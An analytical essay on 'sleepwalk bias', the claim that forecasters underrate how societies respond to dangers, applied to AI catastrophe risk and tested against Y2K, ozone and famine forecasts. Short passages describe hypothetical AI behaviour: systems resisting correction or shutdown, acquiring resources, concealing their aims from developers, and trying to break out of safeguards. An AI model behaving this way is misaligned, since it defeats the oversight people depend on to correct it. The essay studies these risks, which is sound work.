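# Sleepwalk bias and whether powerful AI will alarm societies into acting

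## The question and the terms it needs

Sleepwalk bias is the alleged tendency to predict that people will walk into a disaster that they would actually act to avoid. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named it in a 2016 blog post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. It matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI catastrophe requires both that AI becomes dangerous and that societies fail to stop it. Forecasters who underestimate how well societies will respond will be too pessimistic, even if they are right about how dangerous AI becomes.

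On the optimistic view, AI systems grow more capable gradually, and their dangers become visible along the way. Some accidents and crimes happen, but none does irreparable harm. Newspapers cover them, voters worry, and governments pass rules that tighten as the systems improve. By the time anyone can build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, strong controls on building it are already in force.

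On the pessimistic view, the same systems arrive at the same pace, but few people react for long. An ability that would have frightened the public five years earlier seems ordinary by the time it goes on sale. Each incident is only a little worse than the one before, so none stands out, and public attention moves on before any parliament drafts a bill. Some pessimists expect people to react forcefully in the end, but too late or against the wrong thing.

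Optimists and pessimists of this kind can agree about the technology. A line of arithmetic shows where they part:

P(catastrophe) = P(adequate response) × P(catastrophe, given an adequate response) + P(inadequate response) × P(catastrophe, given an inadequate response)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist and an optimist both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if society responds inadequately and 2% if it responds adequately. They disagree only about how likely an inadequate response is. If the pessimist thinks it is 90% likely and the optimist thinks it is 30% likely, their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe are about 36% and 13%.

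### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago may be ordinary today.

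Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. Because computing power is only a proxy for ability, the law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range of harm. The Californian law sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets it at losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. Other writers mean human extinction. A government might deal well with the risk of fifty deaths and badly with the risk of extinction, so a claim that the response to AI will be adequate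 means little unless it specifies how large a catastrophe it covers.

Discussion of AI catastrophe centers on two routes, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, for instance by getting expert-level help with a biological weapon or by running a cyberattack. Under loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say such a case would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people who deploy those systems where the systems have the access and opportunity to do so.

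Loss of control can happen passively, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer follow or overrule them, or actively, when an AI system resists correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the active form, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system that pursues some goal competently enough may acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody designed it to seek power.

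### Why the worst outcome might allow no second chance

Societies have learned to live with fire, epidemics and car accidents largely by trial and error. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that this method fails for one class of disaster. He distinguished global disasters that humanity can endure, such as a severe recession or even a conventional world war, from those that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. After a disaster of the second kind, nobody could apply the lesson. People therefore have to take precautions based on foresight alone and accept the burden without having seen the harm.

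The best-known application of this reasoning to AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He presents it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and more briefly in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Engineers develop safety methods on systems weaker than themselves, and a method that works on those systems can fail on one smarter than the engineers. With an ordinary machine, they would study the failure and try again. But Yudkowsky expects a hostile or indifferent superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) to kill people quickly and reliably, leaving no one to correct the method. So the engineers must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

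*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws a similar line for emergency planning, between cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly and cases in which it would be impossible. The costly cases call for plans to contain the system, neutralise the threat and recover. In the impossible cases there is no recovery to plan, so the only useful work is done beforehand, to make society robust enough that regaining control would be costly but possible.

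Many experts reject the premise. Bengio and colleagues report that some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superhuman AI would cause human extinction depends on open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Sleepwalk bias is relevant to the last question, because if years of troubling but survivable events come first, people may use that time to act.

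The lack of a second chance may also be a reason to expect action. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians have usually been able to wait for a disaster before regulating because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe would threaten them too, and if they came to believe this, they might treat it as they would a possible war. The argument depends heavily on whether they would come to believe it.

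### Salience, warning shots, focusing events and habituation

Salience is how much attention a danger gets from the public or decision-makers compared with competing concerns. A family with a leaking roof talks of little else during a storm, but in a dry month it spends the repair money on a holiday, though it knows the roof still leaks. In politics, too, a danger can lose salience without anyone changing their mind about how serious it is.

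A warning shot is a less-than-catastrophic event that people take as evidence of a greater danger to come. A harmless skid on an icy bend is a warning shot if it persuades the driver to buy winter tyres, but not if the driver puts it down to bad luck.

Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" in several senses. The EA Forum's glossary entry *Warning shot* restricts it to a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a still worse one by raising concern. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* records a broader usage that covers any alarming event caused by AI, including a system's attempt to break out of its safeguards that people detect before any harm follows. The broad sense is more useful for the present question because it leaves open how much harm people need to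 see before they act, and because it includes the AI break-ins of 2026. Depending on the sense used, someone who predicts a warning shot may be predicting anything from mass death to a brief disruption at one software company.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that moves a problem up the political agenda. For example, residents might ask for a pedestrian crossing for six years without success, until a car hits a child and the council debates the crossing at its next meeting. Unlike a warning shot, a focusing event need not be a sign of anything worse to come. Some events are both, but a near miss in a laboratory may be a warning shot for the engineers who saw it and have no effect on any political agenda, because nobody else heard of it.

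Habituation is the weakening of a reaction as people get used to a repeated or slowly growing danger. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway wakes at every train in the first week and sleeps through all of them by the second month. This is harmless because the trains don't put them in danger. Habituation does harm when the danger grows while the reaction shrinks. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post sceptical of waiting for a wake-up call, calls this possibility for AI "frog boiling", in which people gradually get used to a new normal and miss either the event or what it implies.

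### A claim about forecasters and a claim about the world

Two claims often appear together in arguments about sleepwalking. The first is that forecasters underrate how strongly people will react to a danger. The second is that people will react adequately to AI. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose a man predicts every morning whether his flatmate will miss her train. Over twenty working days he predicts fifteen misses, and she misses eight. He underrates her, but she is still unreliable, and anyone who depends on her being on time has reason to worry. If he had predicted only one miss in the twenty days and she had missed one, he would have shown no bias and she would have been punctual.

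The same combinations are possible with AI. Forecasters might put the chance of an inadequate response at 90% when the evidence supports 60%. They would then have the bias Schubert described, but an inadequate response would still be more likely than not. Or they might put the chance at 10% and be right, in which case their forecasts show no sleepwalk bias and the response will probably be adequate. Schubert claimed only that forecasters are biased. He presented the bias as a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which stronger opposing reasons could outweigh. He contrasted this with the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid a disaster it can see approaching slowly.

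The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that forecasters are biased requires comparing a fair sample of forecasts with what people then did. The forecasts have to be unconditional, meaning that they predict what will happen once people's responses are taken into account. Whether the response to AI will be adequate depends on AI itself, the institutions that would have to respond, and the time they would have, so the evidence has to cover all three. A long record of excessive gloom about other dangers would support a more hopeful starting estimate for AI, but it could not settle the matter, because AI may differ from those dangers in the respects that let people escape them.

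### The four links in the optimistic case

For a visible danger to end in an adequate response, four things have to happen:

1. The danger becomes visible in time.
2. Visibility causes lasting alarm.
3. Alarm becomes policy.
4. The policy is early enough and well aimed.

The later sections examine the bias and how forecasts of earlier dangers turned out, then test these links in this order.

For a harm to be visible, people outside the laboratory have to learn of it and connect it with AI while prevention is still possible. Their alarm then has to outlast the news coverage, even as people get used to the danger, because legislation takes months or years. To turn alarm into policy, someone with authority has to act against the interests of those who gain from faster development, and it helps greatly if a workable proposal already exists. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists similar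 conditions for a single event and adds that the event has to turn people against further AI development. An AI-enabled cyberattack could instead persuade a government to buy more AI for its defence.

A strong policy can still fail to achieve its aim. It may restrict a conspicuous use of AI but not the most dangerous research, or bind the developers of one country while their rivals carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models rival developers as players in a game and predicts that a warning shot would leave their race largely unchanged unless it led to rules that changed what each of them stood to gain or lose.

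A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than its individual links suggest. If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the previous ones have held, all four hold about 41% of the time. At 90% each, they hold about 66% of the time. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation may be too harsh, because a society can sometimes act even if a link fails. Officials can act on a confidential briefing without any public alarm, as governments sometimes do with military threats. A society that fails to respond to one incident may also respond to the next, so long as the first was survivable. The number of such chances depends on how AI develops, and people who expect a sudden jump to superhuman systems expect very few.

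## Sleepwalk bias: the claim and its proposed causes

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert starts from several forecasts that did not come true. Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disaster, exhausted resources, or mass computer failure at the turn of the millennium (the Y2K problem). Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but people who felt the pressure worked hard and inventively to prevent it. In his view, the forecasters showed sleepwalk bias by failing to account for that effort.

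Schubert chose the examples to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common the error is. He suggests that people make it because it is hard to predict how others will respond and because they confuse predictions with warnings.

### Extrapolating a trend

Extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to stop it. If cases of a disease are doubling every week, anyone can project the next month by assuming they keep doubling. To project the response as well, they would have to guess when people will get scared, what they will stop doing, whether the mayor will close the schools, and how long everyone will put up with the disruption.

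Epidemics let researchers measure this error, because they can run the same model with and without a human response. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015) did this for a 2014 outbreak in Liberia in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*. They fitted a model to the cases reported in June and July, then ran it forward to 1 November, including the extra treatment beds the county received but assuming that people's behaviour would not change. Half of their 1,000 simulations produced at least 13,411 reported cases, whereas the real outbreak produced 623. The model fitted the real outbreak well when it included a public campaign that persuaded people to seek treatment sooner and bury the dead safely. The researchers made the comparison afterwards, so the 13,411 figure was not a forecast issued at the time, and they warn that it rests on little data.

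Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, found a smaller error when they fitted several models to COVID-19 deaths from March to July 2020 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia. One model kept the rate of transmission constant, while the others let it fall as deaths rose. In all 20 places, the constant-rate model gave a higher estimate of the share of people who would eventually catch the virus. The median gap was about three percentage points, and the largest, in Wisconsin, was nearly eight. But the same model also underestimated how contagious the virus was, because people's caution had already flattened the curve to which it was fitted. Forecasters who ignore the public's response can therefore overestimate the final toll while underestimating the underlying danger.

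Both studies support Schubert's mechanism, but an epidemic is a favourable case for it because people see neighbours fall ill and can protect themselves by staying at home, without waiting for a law.

People can also extrapolate the current response to a risk. Chatonsky (2026) writes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that humanity has identified two civilisation-scale risks, climate change and AI, and that it takes the first seriously but is "barely" doing the same for the second. This describes the effort in mid-2026. A reader who treats it as a forecast, assuming that the effort will stay the same while the danger grows, makes the mistake Schubert has in mind.

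### Sliding between predictions and warnings

A warning, or conditional forecast, states what will happen if no one takes further action. A prediction, or unconditional forecast, takes into account what people will do. A surveyor who tells a homeowner "this roof will come down in the winter" is probably giving a warning. She expects the owner to repair the roof, so she doesn't expect it to collapse.

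Schubert thinks that speakers often fail to keep the two apart, which makes a sound warning look like a prediction that was much too gloomy. Thomas Malthus, the economist remembered for predicting that population growth would outrun the food supply, may be an example. A commenter on Schubert's post objected that Malthus had described what would happen if the population grew without limit, without claiming that it must. If so, Malthus didn't misjudge people's behaviour, and those who dropped the condition mistook his warning for a prediction.

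Some speakers may have a motive to drop the condition "if nobody acts" themselves. Schubert points out that everybody knows somebody will act, so a conditional warning may not move its audience. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a Substack essay that builds on Schubert's post, suggests that climate scientists face this choice. They tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. The essay attributes this to a fear that forecasts allowing for society's efforts would weaken those efforts. It does not test this explanation against others, such as journalists' preference for alarming quotations.

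The same essay argues that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated conditions. One forecaster may assume that companies will spend heavily on safety and that governments will regulate strictly, while another assumes neither. If both stated their conditions, they might find that they agree about the risk in each scenario and differ only over which is likely.

### How much the bias changes a forecast

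Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 60% without a strong response and 10% with one, and that the chance of a strong response is 80%. The overall risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

A forecaster who accepts both risk figures but puts the chance of a strong response at only 30% gets

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%

All 25 percentage points of the difference come from underestimating the people who would respond. If she announced only "60%", the figure would be correct as a warning but three times too high as a prediction.

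The size of the error depends on how much a response helps. If a strong response lowered the risk only from 60% to 55%, the two estimates would be 56% and 58.5%. Someone who believes no feasible response would work can therefore admit to sleepwalk bias and stay almost as pessimistic as before.

Schubert calls the bias only a *pro tanto* reason for less worry, because other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose the forecaster raises her estimate of the chance of a strong response from 30% to 80%, but also learns that the danger is worse than she thought, at 90% without a strong response and 40% with one. Her new estimate of the danger is 50%, higher than her original one, even though she has removed the bias. Schubert also allows that people who study existential risk for a living may already have overcome the bias, or even have overcorrected for it. In the original example, a forecaster who put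 the chance of a strong response at 95% would estimate the danger at 12.5%, well below the true 20%.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The arithmetic so far leaves out the possibility that people respond because of the forecast. A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it in ways that make it less accurate.

Let *f* be the published forecast, and suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of a strong response equals *f*. The more alarming the forecast, the likelier the response. With the same risks of 10% and 60%, the true risk becomes

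*f* × 0.1 + (1 − *f*) × 0.6 = 0.6 − 0.5*f*

| Published forecast | True risk once people have reacted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Only a forecast of 40% would remain accurate after publication. If a forecaster published 60%, the risk would fall to 30%. If she then published 30%, she would be wrong again, because the risk would rise to 45%. If she kept correcting her forecast to match the latest risk, the risk would move to 37.5% and then to about 41%, alternating below and above 40% as it got closer.

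Economists have worried about this problem since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If the outcome is plotted against the forecast in a square, a line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

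The guarantee fails where there are jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above 50%. In the example, distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and one always occurs without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or less allows it, so no forecast can be right. This problem, known as the prophet's dilemma, is probably rare in practice. Although a parliament either passes a bill or does not, the chance that it passes the bill may rise smoothly with public alarm.

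Conditional forecasts can avoid this problem. The forecast "a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that this approach is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action named in the condition. If the forecast also persuades people to stay at home voluntarily, a condition about official rules does not cover all of the forecast's effects. In addition, once the officials have acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not, so half of the forecast can never be checked.

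An inaccurate forecast can do more good than a self-consistent one. In the table, publishing 100% produces the lowest risk and the least accurate forecast. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the catastrophe than about her record therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and Schubert suggests that this may be why some people predict disaster. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react to them, but that such forecasts can be worthless. In the distancing example, she could toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. Large outbreaks would follow about half the time, matching her average forecast, but neither number would help the officials.

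Exaggeration can be dangerous too, because alarm does not always produce useful effort. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system to forecast crises caused by advanced AI, warns that a widely trusted gloomy forecast could fulfil itself by causing panic, a scramble for resources, or resignation. The chance of a strong response might then rise with *f* up to a point and fall beyond it. The proposal also warns that a forecaster whose predictions keep failing loses the public's trust, even if the predictions fail because people acted on them. It recommends wording forecasts conditionally and presenting several scenarios side by side.

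Optimistic forecasts can also be self-defeating. In the example, publishing a forecast of 20% leads to a true risk of 50%, because reassured people do less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a candidate whose victory seems so certain that supporters don't bother to vote. The optimistic estimate of a 20% risk of catastrophe was based on an 80% chance of a strong response. If that response depended on people being frightened, publishing the estimate would undermine it. Schubert therefore thinks it would be dangerous if the idea of sleepwalk bias led people to put less effort into preventing existential catastrophes.

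### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, who created the comic strip *Dilbert*, stated no exceptions to his law that humanity avoids a slow-moving disaster "whenever" it can see one coming. His examples were the famine that better farming averted, the nuclear war that never came, the oil that did not run out, and the American debt that did not wreck the economy. In a blog post reproduced in FreedomWorks' *The Future?*, he applied this reasoning to global warming and argued that no climate model can predict human resourcefulness.

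A single slow disaster that people saw coming and failed to avoid would refute the law, whereas Schubert's claim about forecasters could still be true after many of them.

Adams's list has other weaknesses. A commenter on Schubert's post doubted that decades of nuclear standoff, several near launches and the surprise collapse of the Soviet Union amounted to foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it. Luck may have played a large part. The list also could not include a failure to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it.

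Adams also assumes that slowness helps. A Wilson Center report on slow threats argues nearly the opposite. It says slow problems seldom move people to act, even when they get attention, because human brains did not evolve to react to large dangers that build up gradually. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, describe such threats as small, hardly noticeable changes that add up to large effects. A slow disaster gives people more time to act but less reason to start in any given month. Adams's law covers only disasters that humanity can see coming, which excludes many of the cases in which slowness does harm.

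### When people do sleepwalk

After commenters raised counterexamples such as the First World War and the *Titanic*, Schubert added five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely, each of which raises a question about AI.

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react. If AI systems improve step by step over many years, parliaments have time to legislate. If a system could rapidly improve itself, they might have weeks. Even a society that wakes up may manage only a late strong reaction, with little planning behind it.
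2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. Schubert's examples are the financial crisis of 2008 and, possibly, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Developers see a new model's behaviour before anyone else does, and a system that concealed its aims might mislead even them.
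3. The danger is observable but not salient enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters. People may tell a pollster that AI frightens them and then vote on rents and wages.
4. Conflict or free-riding stands in the way. Schubert cites the First World War for conflict and climate change for both low salience and free-riding. A company or country that slows its AI work bears the cost alone, shares the added safety with everybody, and may see a rival overtake it.
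5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI system more capable than its makers the goals they intend.

The first three conditions affect whether people notice the danger in time, and the last two affect whether they can then do anything about it. Rivalry between AI developers makes the fourth condition hard to dismiss, while experts disagree sharply about speed and technical difficulty.

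Schubert guesses that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't, so their predictions of sleepwalking vary less than actual sleepwalking does. Suppose the chance that people sleepwalk is 10% for each of five dangers and 70% for each of five others. A forecaster who says 50% every time shows sleepwalk bias, because she is too pessimistic on average (the true average is 40%). But she is too optimistic by 20 points about the five worse dangers. If AI is one of those five, lowering her forecasts to 40% to correct the average error would make her forecast for AI worse. Schubert therefore recommends modelling the likely response to each existential risk separately.

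### Neighbouring ideas

Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological somnambulism* applies to AI the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that people sleepwalk through technological change without thinking hard about what it does to their lives. Winner's claim describes the public, whereas sleepwalk bias describes forecasters. If he is right, a forecaster who expects the public to sleepwalk may not be biased.

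Optimism bias is the tendency to expect things to turn out better than the evidence warrants, particularly for oneself. Normalcy bias leads people to disbelieve or play down warnings of a disaster, as when a family stays at home during a flood warning because the river has never reached the house. Both make people too hopeful, while sleepwalk bias makes them too gloomy, but these errors can coexist because they can affect different people or different judgments. The family underrates the flood, while an official may underrate how many families will leave once the water reaches the street. One person can also make both errors, by thinking a flood unlikely and expecting her neighbours to respond badly if it comes. Normalcy bias does limit how far anyone should correct for sleepwalk bias, because it is one reason people sometimes fail to act.

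The preparedness paradox is an error people make in hindsight. When people prevent a disaster, little harm occurs, and observers conclude that the danger was never serious. For example, a seaside town hires a lifeguard after two drownings. Nobody drowns for the next five summers, so the council decides that the beach is safe and cuts the post.

This makes it hard to use averted disasters as evidence. If a forecaster predicts a catastrophe and none follows, she may have underrated the response, which would be sleepwalk bias, or overrated the danger. An observer who falls for the preparedness paradox will choose the second explanation too readily, and may then resist precautions against the next danger. Someone keen to prove sleepwalk bias can instead credit human effort with stopping a threat that was never real. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence of what would have happened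 if people had done nothing, for instance from places that took no precautions.

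## What past warnings of disaster show

People can cite Y2K, the ozone layer and the predicted famines that never came to argue that forecasters underrate people's response to danger, or cite the First World War, the 2008 financial crisis and climate change to argue the opposite. Neither set of examples can show how often forecasters err, because whoever chose them already knew most of the outcomes.

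The preparedness paradox is a second difficulty, because an averted disaster and a false alarm leave the same uneventful record.

The historical record contains no case of human extinction. If a thousand civilisations each ran a 50% risk of destroying themselves, about 500 would survive, and historians in all 500 would find no extinctions in their past. They would find the same if the risk had been 1%. Humanity's survival so far is therefore very weak evidence of how good it is at avoiding extinction. The problem is much smaller for wars, famines and crashes, which leave many survivors to record them. Past disasters can show how societies respond to dangers they can survive, but applying that lesson to extinction assumes they would respond to both in a similar way.

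### A fair test, and two partial attempts

A fair test would start with forecasts collected without regard to whether they came true, such as every forecast of large-scale harm in one parliament's committee reports from 1950 to 2000. Researchers would draw a random sample and record when each forecast was made and the date by which it should come true. Someone who did not know the outcomes would then classify each forecast as conditional or unconditional, before anyone looked up what happened.

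If 100 unconditional forecasts gave disaster an average chance of 40%, and 25 disasters followed, the forecasters were too gloomy by 15 percentage points. But they might have overestimated the danger rather than underestimated how people would respond to it. To isolate sleepwalk bias, the researchers would also need to compare forecasts of the response, such as "parliament will not ban this chemical by 1990", with what happened. Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if nobody takes further action, would be less useful because researchers could check them only where nobody did.

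A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* asked for a representative sample of this kind but said it would be hard to gather. Schubert does not attempt one in the post.

For *The Global Warming Alarm*, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms resembling the one over climate change. They collected 71 proposals and kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had backed a forecast of human catastrophe and called for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate.

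That result is weaker evidence that forecasters are too gloomy than it appears. The experts nominated cases after the outcomes were known, in response to a question about "alarms", a word people rarely use for a warning that came true. The coding is also doubtful. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two cases he knew. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast that it causes lung cancer as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Gelman did not think this was a reasonable summary of what experts believe.

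Even if every case were coded correctly, the study could not separate false alarms from averted disasters. According to a 2013 opinion piece about the study in The Washington Times, governments imposed regulations in 23 of the 25 cases where people had called for them, so some of the forecasts may have failed because the regulations worked.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and checked each against the scientific evidence. Only four proved to be false alarms, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. One of the real risks was acid rain, which critics had called harmless but which a US government assessment found had damaged high-altitude spruce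 and fir forests.

However, four out of 88 understates how often alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Their chapter belongs to a European Environment Agency series whose first volume, in 2001, covered only warnings that people had ignored. Someone who read only that volume would conclude that societies always sleepwalk into disaster, while someone who read only Green and Armstrong would conclude that alarms are never justified.

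Neither study measured sleepwalk bias. What remains is to take individual dangers and ask what forecasters expected of the people involved.

### Y2K

Many early computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. This caused problems well before 2000. According to one story, a British supermarket's stock system rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because it calculated that the meat was nearly 90 years old. By the late 1990s, experts feared that power, banking and air traffic systems would all fail at once.

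*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the Y2K problem at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but the evidence for them is weak. On 1 January 2000 there were many small failures and no serious disruption anywhere.

In March 1999, the same Senate committee had predicted in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that the United States would see no major breakdown of essential services and that the most serious effects would be abroad, according to Internet Scout's summary. Only the domestic prediction proved correct. The committee later called the low level of disruption in other countries "somewhat surprising" and offered four possible reasons: it had lacked good information about those countries, and it had underestimated how much repair work they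 did in the last two months of 1999, how far multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare, and how well late starters' emergency plans would work. The last three are errors about how people would respond, and all three made the forecast too gloomy.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the New Year was quiet because the danger had been small all along, and that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country came through unharmed. So did small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical system failing. Quiggin thought most system owners should have waited and repaired whatever broke. He blamed the overspending partly on the threat of lawsuits, because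 a manager who spent too much risked little, while one who waited and suffered a failure could expect to lose in court.

Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) defends the Y2K work. Thomas had run Deloitte's Y2K services, so he had a reputation at stake, as did Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. Thomas's best evidence comes from tests. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system let nobody in or out. Some faults were also missed and did harm. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

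The countries that supposedly did nothing support Quiggin's argument less than they first appear to. Figures that Thomas quotes put Italy's spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, about half the $195 spent in the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, added that late starters paid less for the same work, because repairs that had cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. But the Center's figures also show Bulgaria spending $2 per telephone line and Sweden $318, with no clear difference in outcomes. Bulgaria depended less on computers, which explains some of that gap but probably not all of it.

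The evidence suggests that the Y2K danger was real in the systems that failed their tests, where remedial work prevented harm, but exaggerated for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. Analysts had expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, and by the end of 1999 they had cut their estimate to 0.001%. Y2K is therefore one good example, with known dates, of forecasters underestimating the response to a danger, but their pessimism came partly from overestimating the danger.

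### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Their warning was conditional on the world continuing to release the gases.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers fought wider controls and other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation without requiring any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a nearly complete phase-out.

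AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as results of the ozone hole, but the Vienna Convention was adopted in March 1985, two months before the discovery of the hole was published. The hole probably sped up the cuts to CFCs agreed in Montreal in 1987, but diplomats had already spent years setting up the forum for negotiating them. Producers had also changed their minds. DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell substitutes, so a ban threatened its profits much less than it would have ten years earlier.

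The danger was almost certainly real. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would lose about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. The case is weaker as evidence of a bias among forecasters, because few of them recorded predictions about what governments would do. In 1986 Rowland asked what use it was to predict such things if people would only stand around and wait for them to come true, and governments agreed on a treaty a year later. But his question reads more like a reproach than a forecast, so it would be hard to classify in a fair test.

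### Food and raw materials

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". His forecast was unconditional and expressly dismissed the possibility that a response could prevent the deaths. Famines did kill people in the Sahel and Bangladesh in that decade, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), also famous for its gloom, made a more careful, conditional forecast. Its computer model projected collapse within a hundred years if current trends in population, industry and resource use continued. That deadline has not passed, and the trends may not continue.

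Ehrlich was wrong about food largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Alarm played some part, since drought and fear of famine pushed the Indian government to import the new seed in bulk. But plant breeders in Mexico had started breeding the new wheat more than twenty years before Ehrlich's book appeared.

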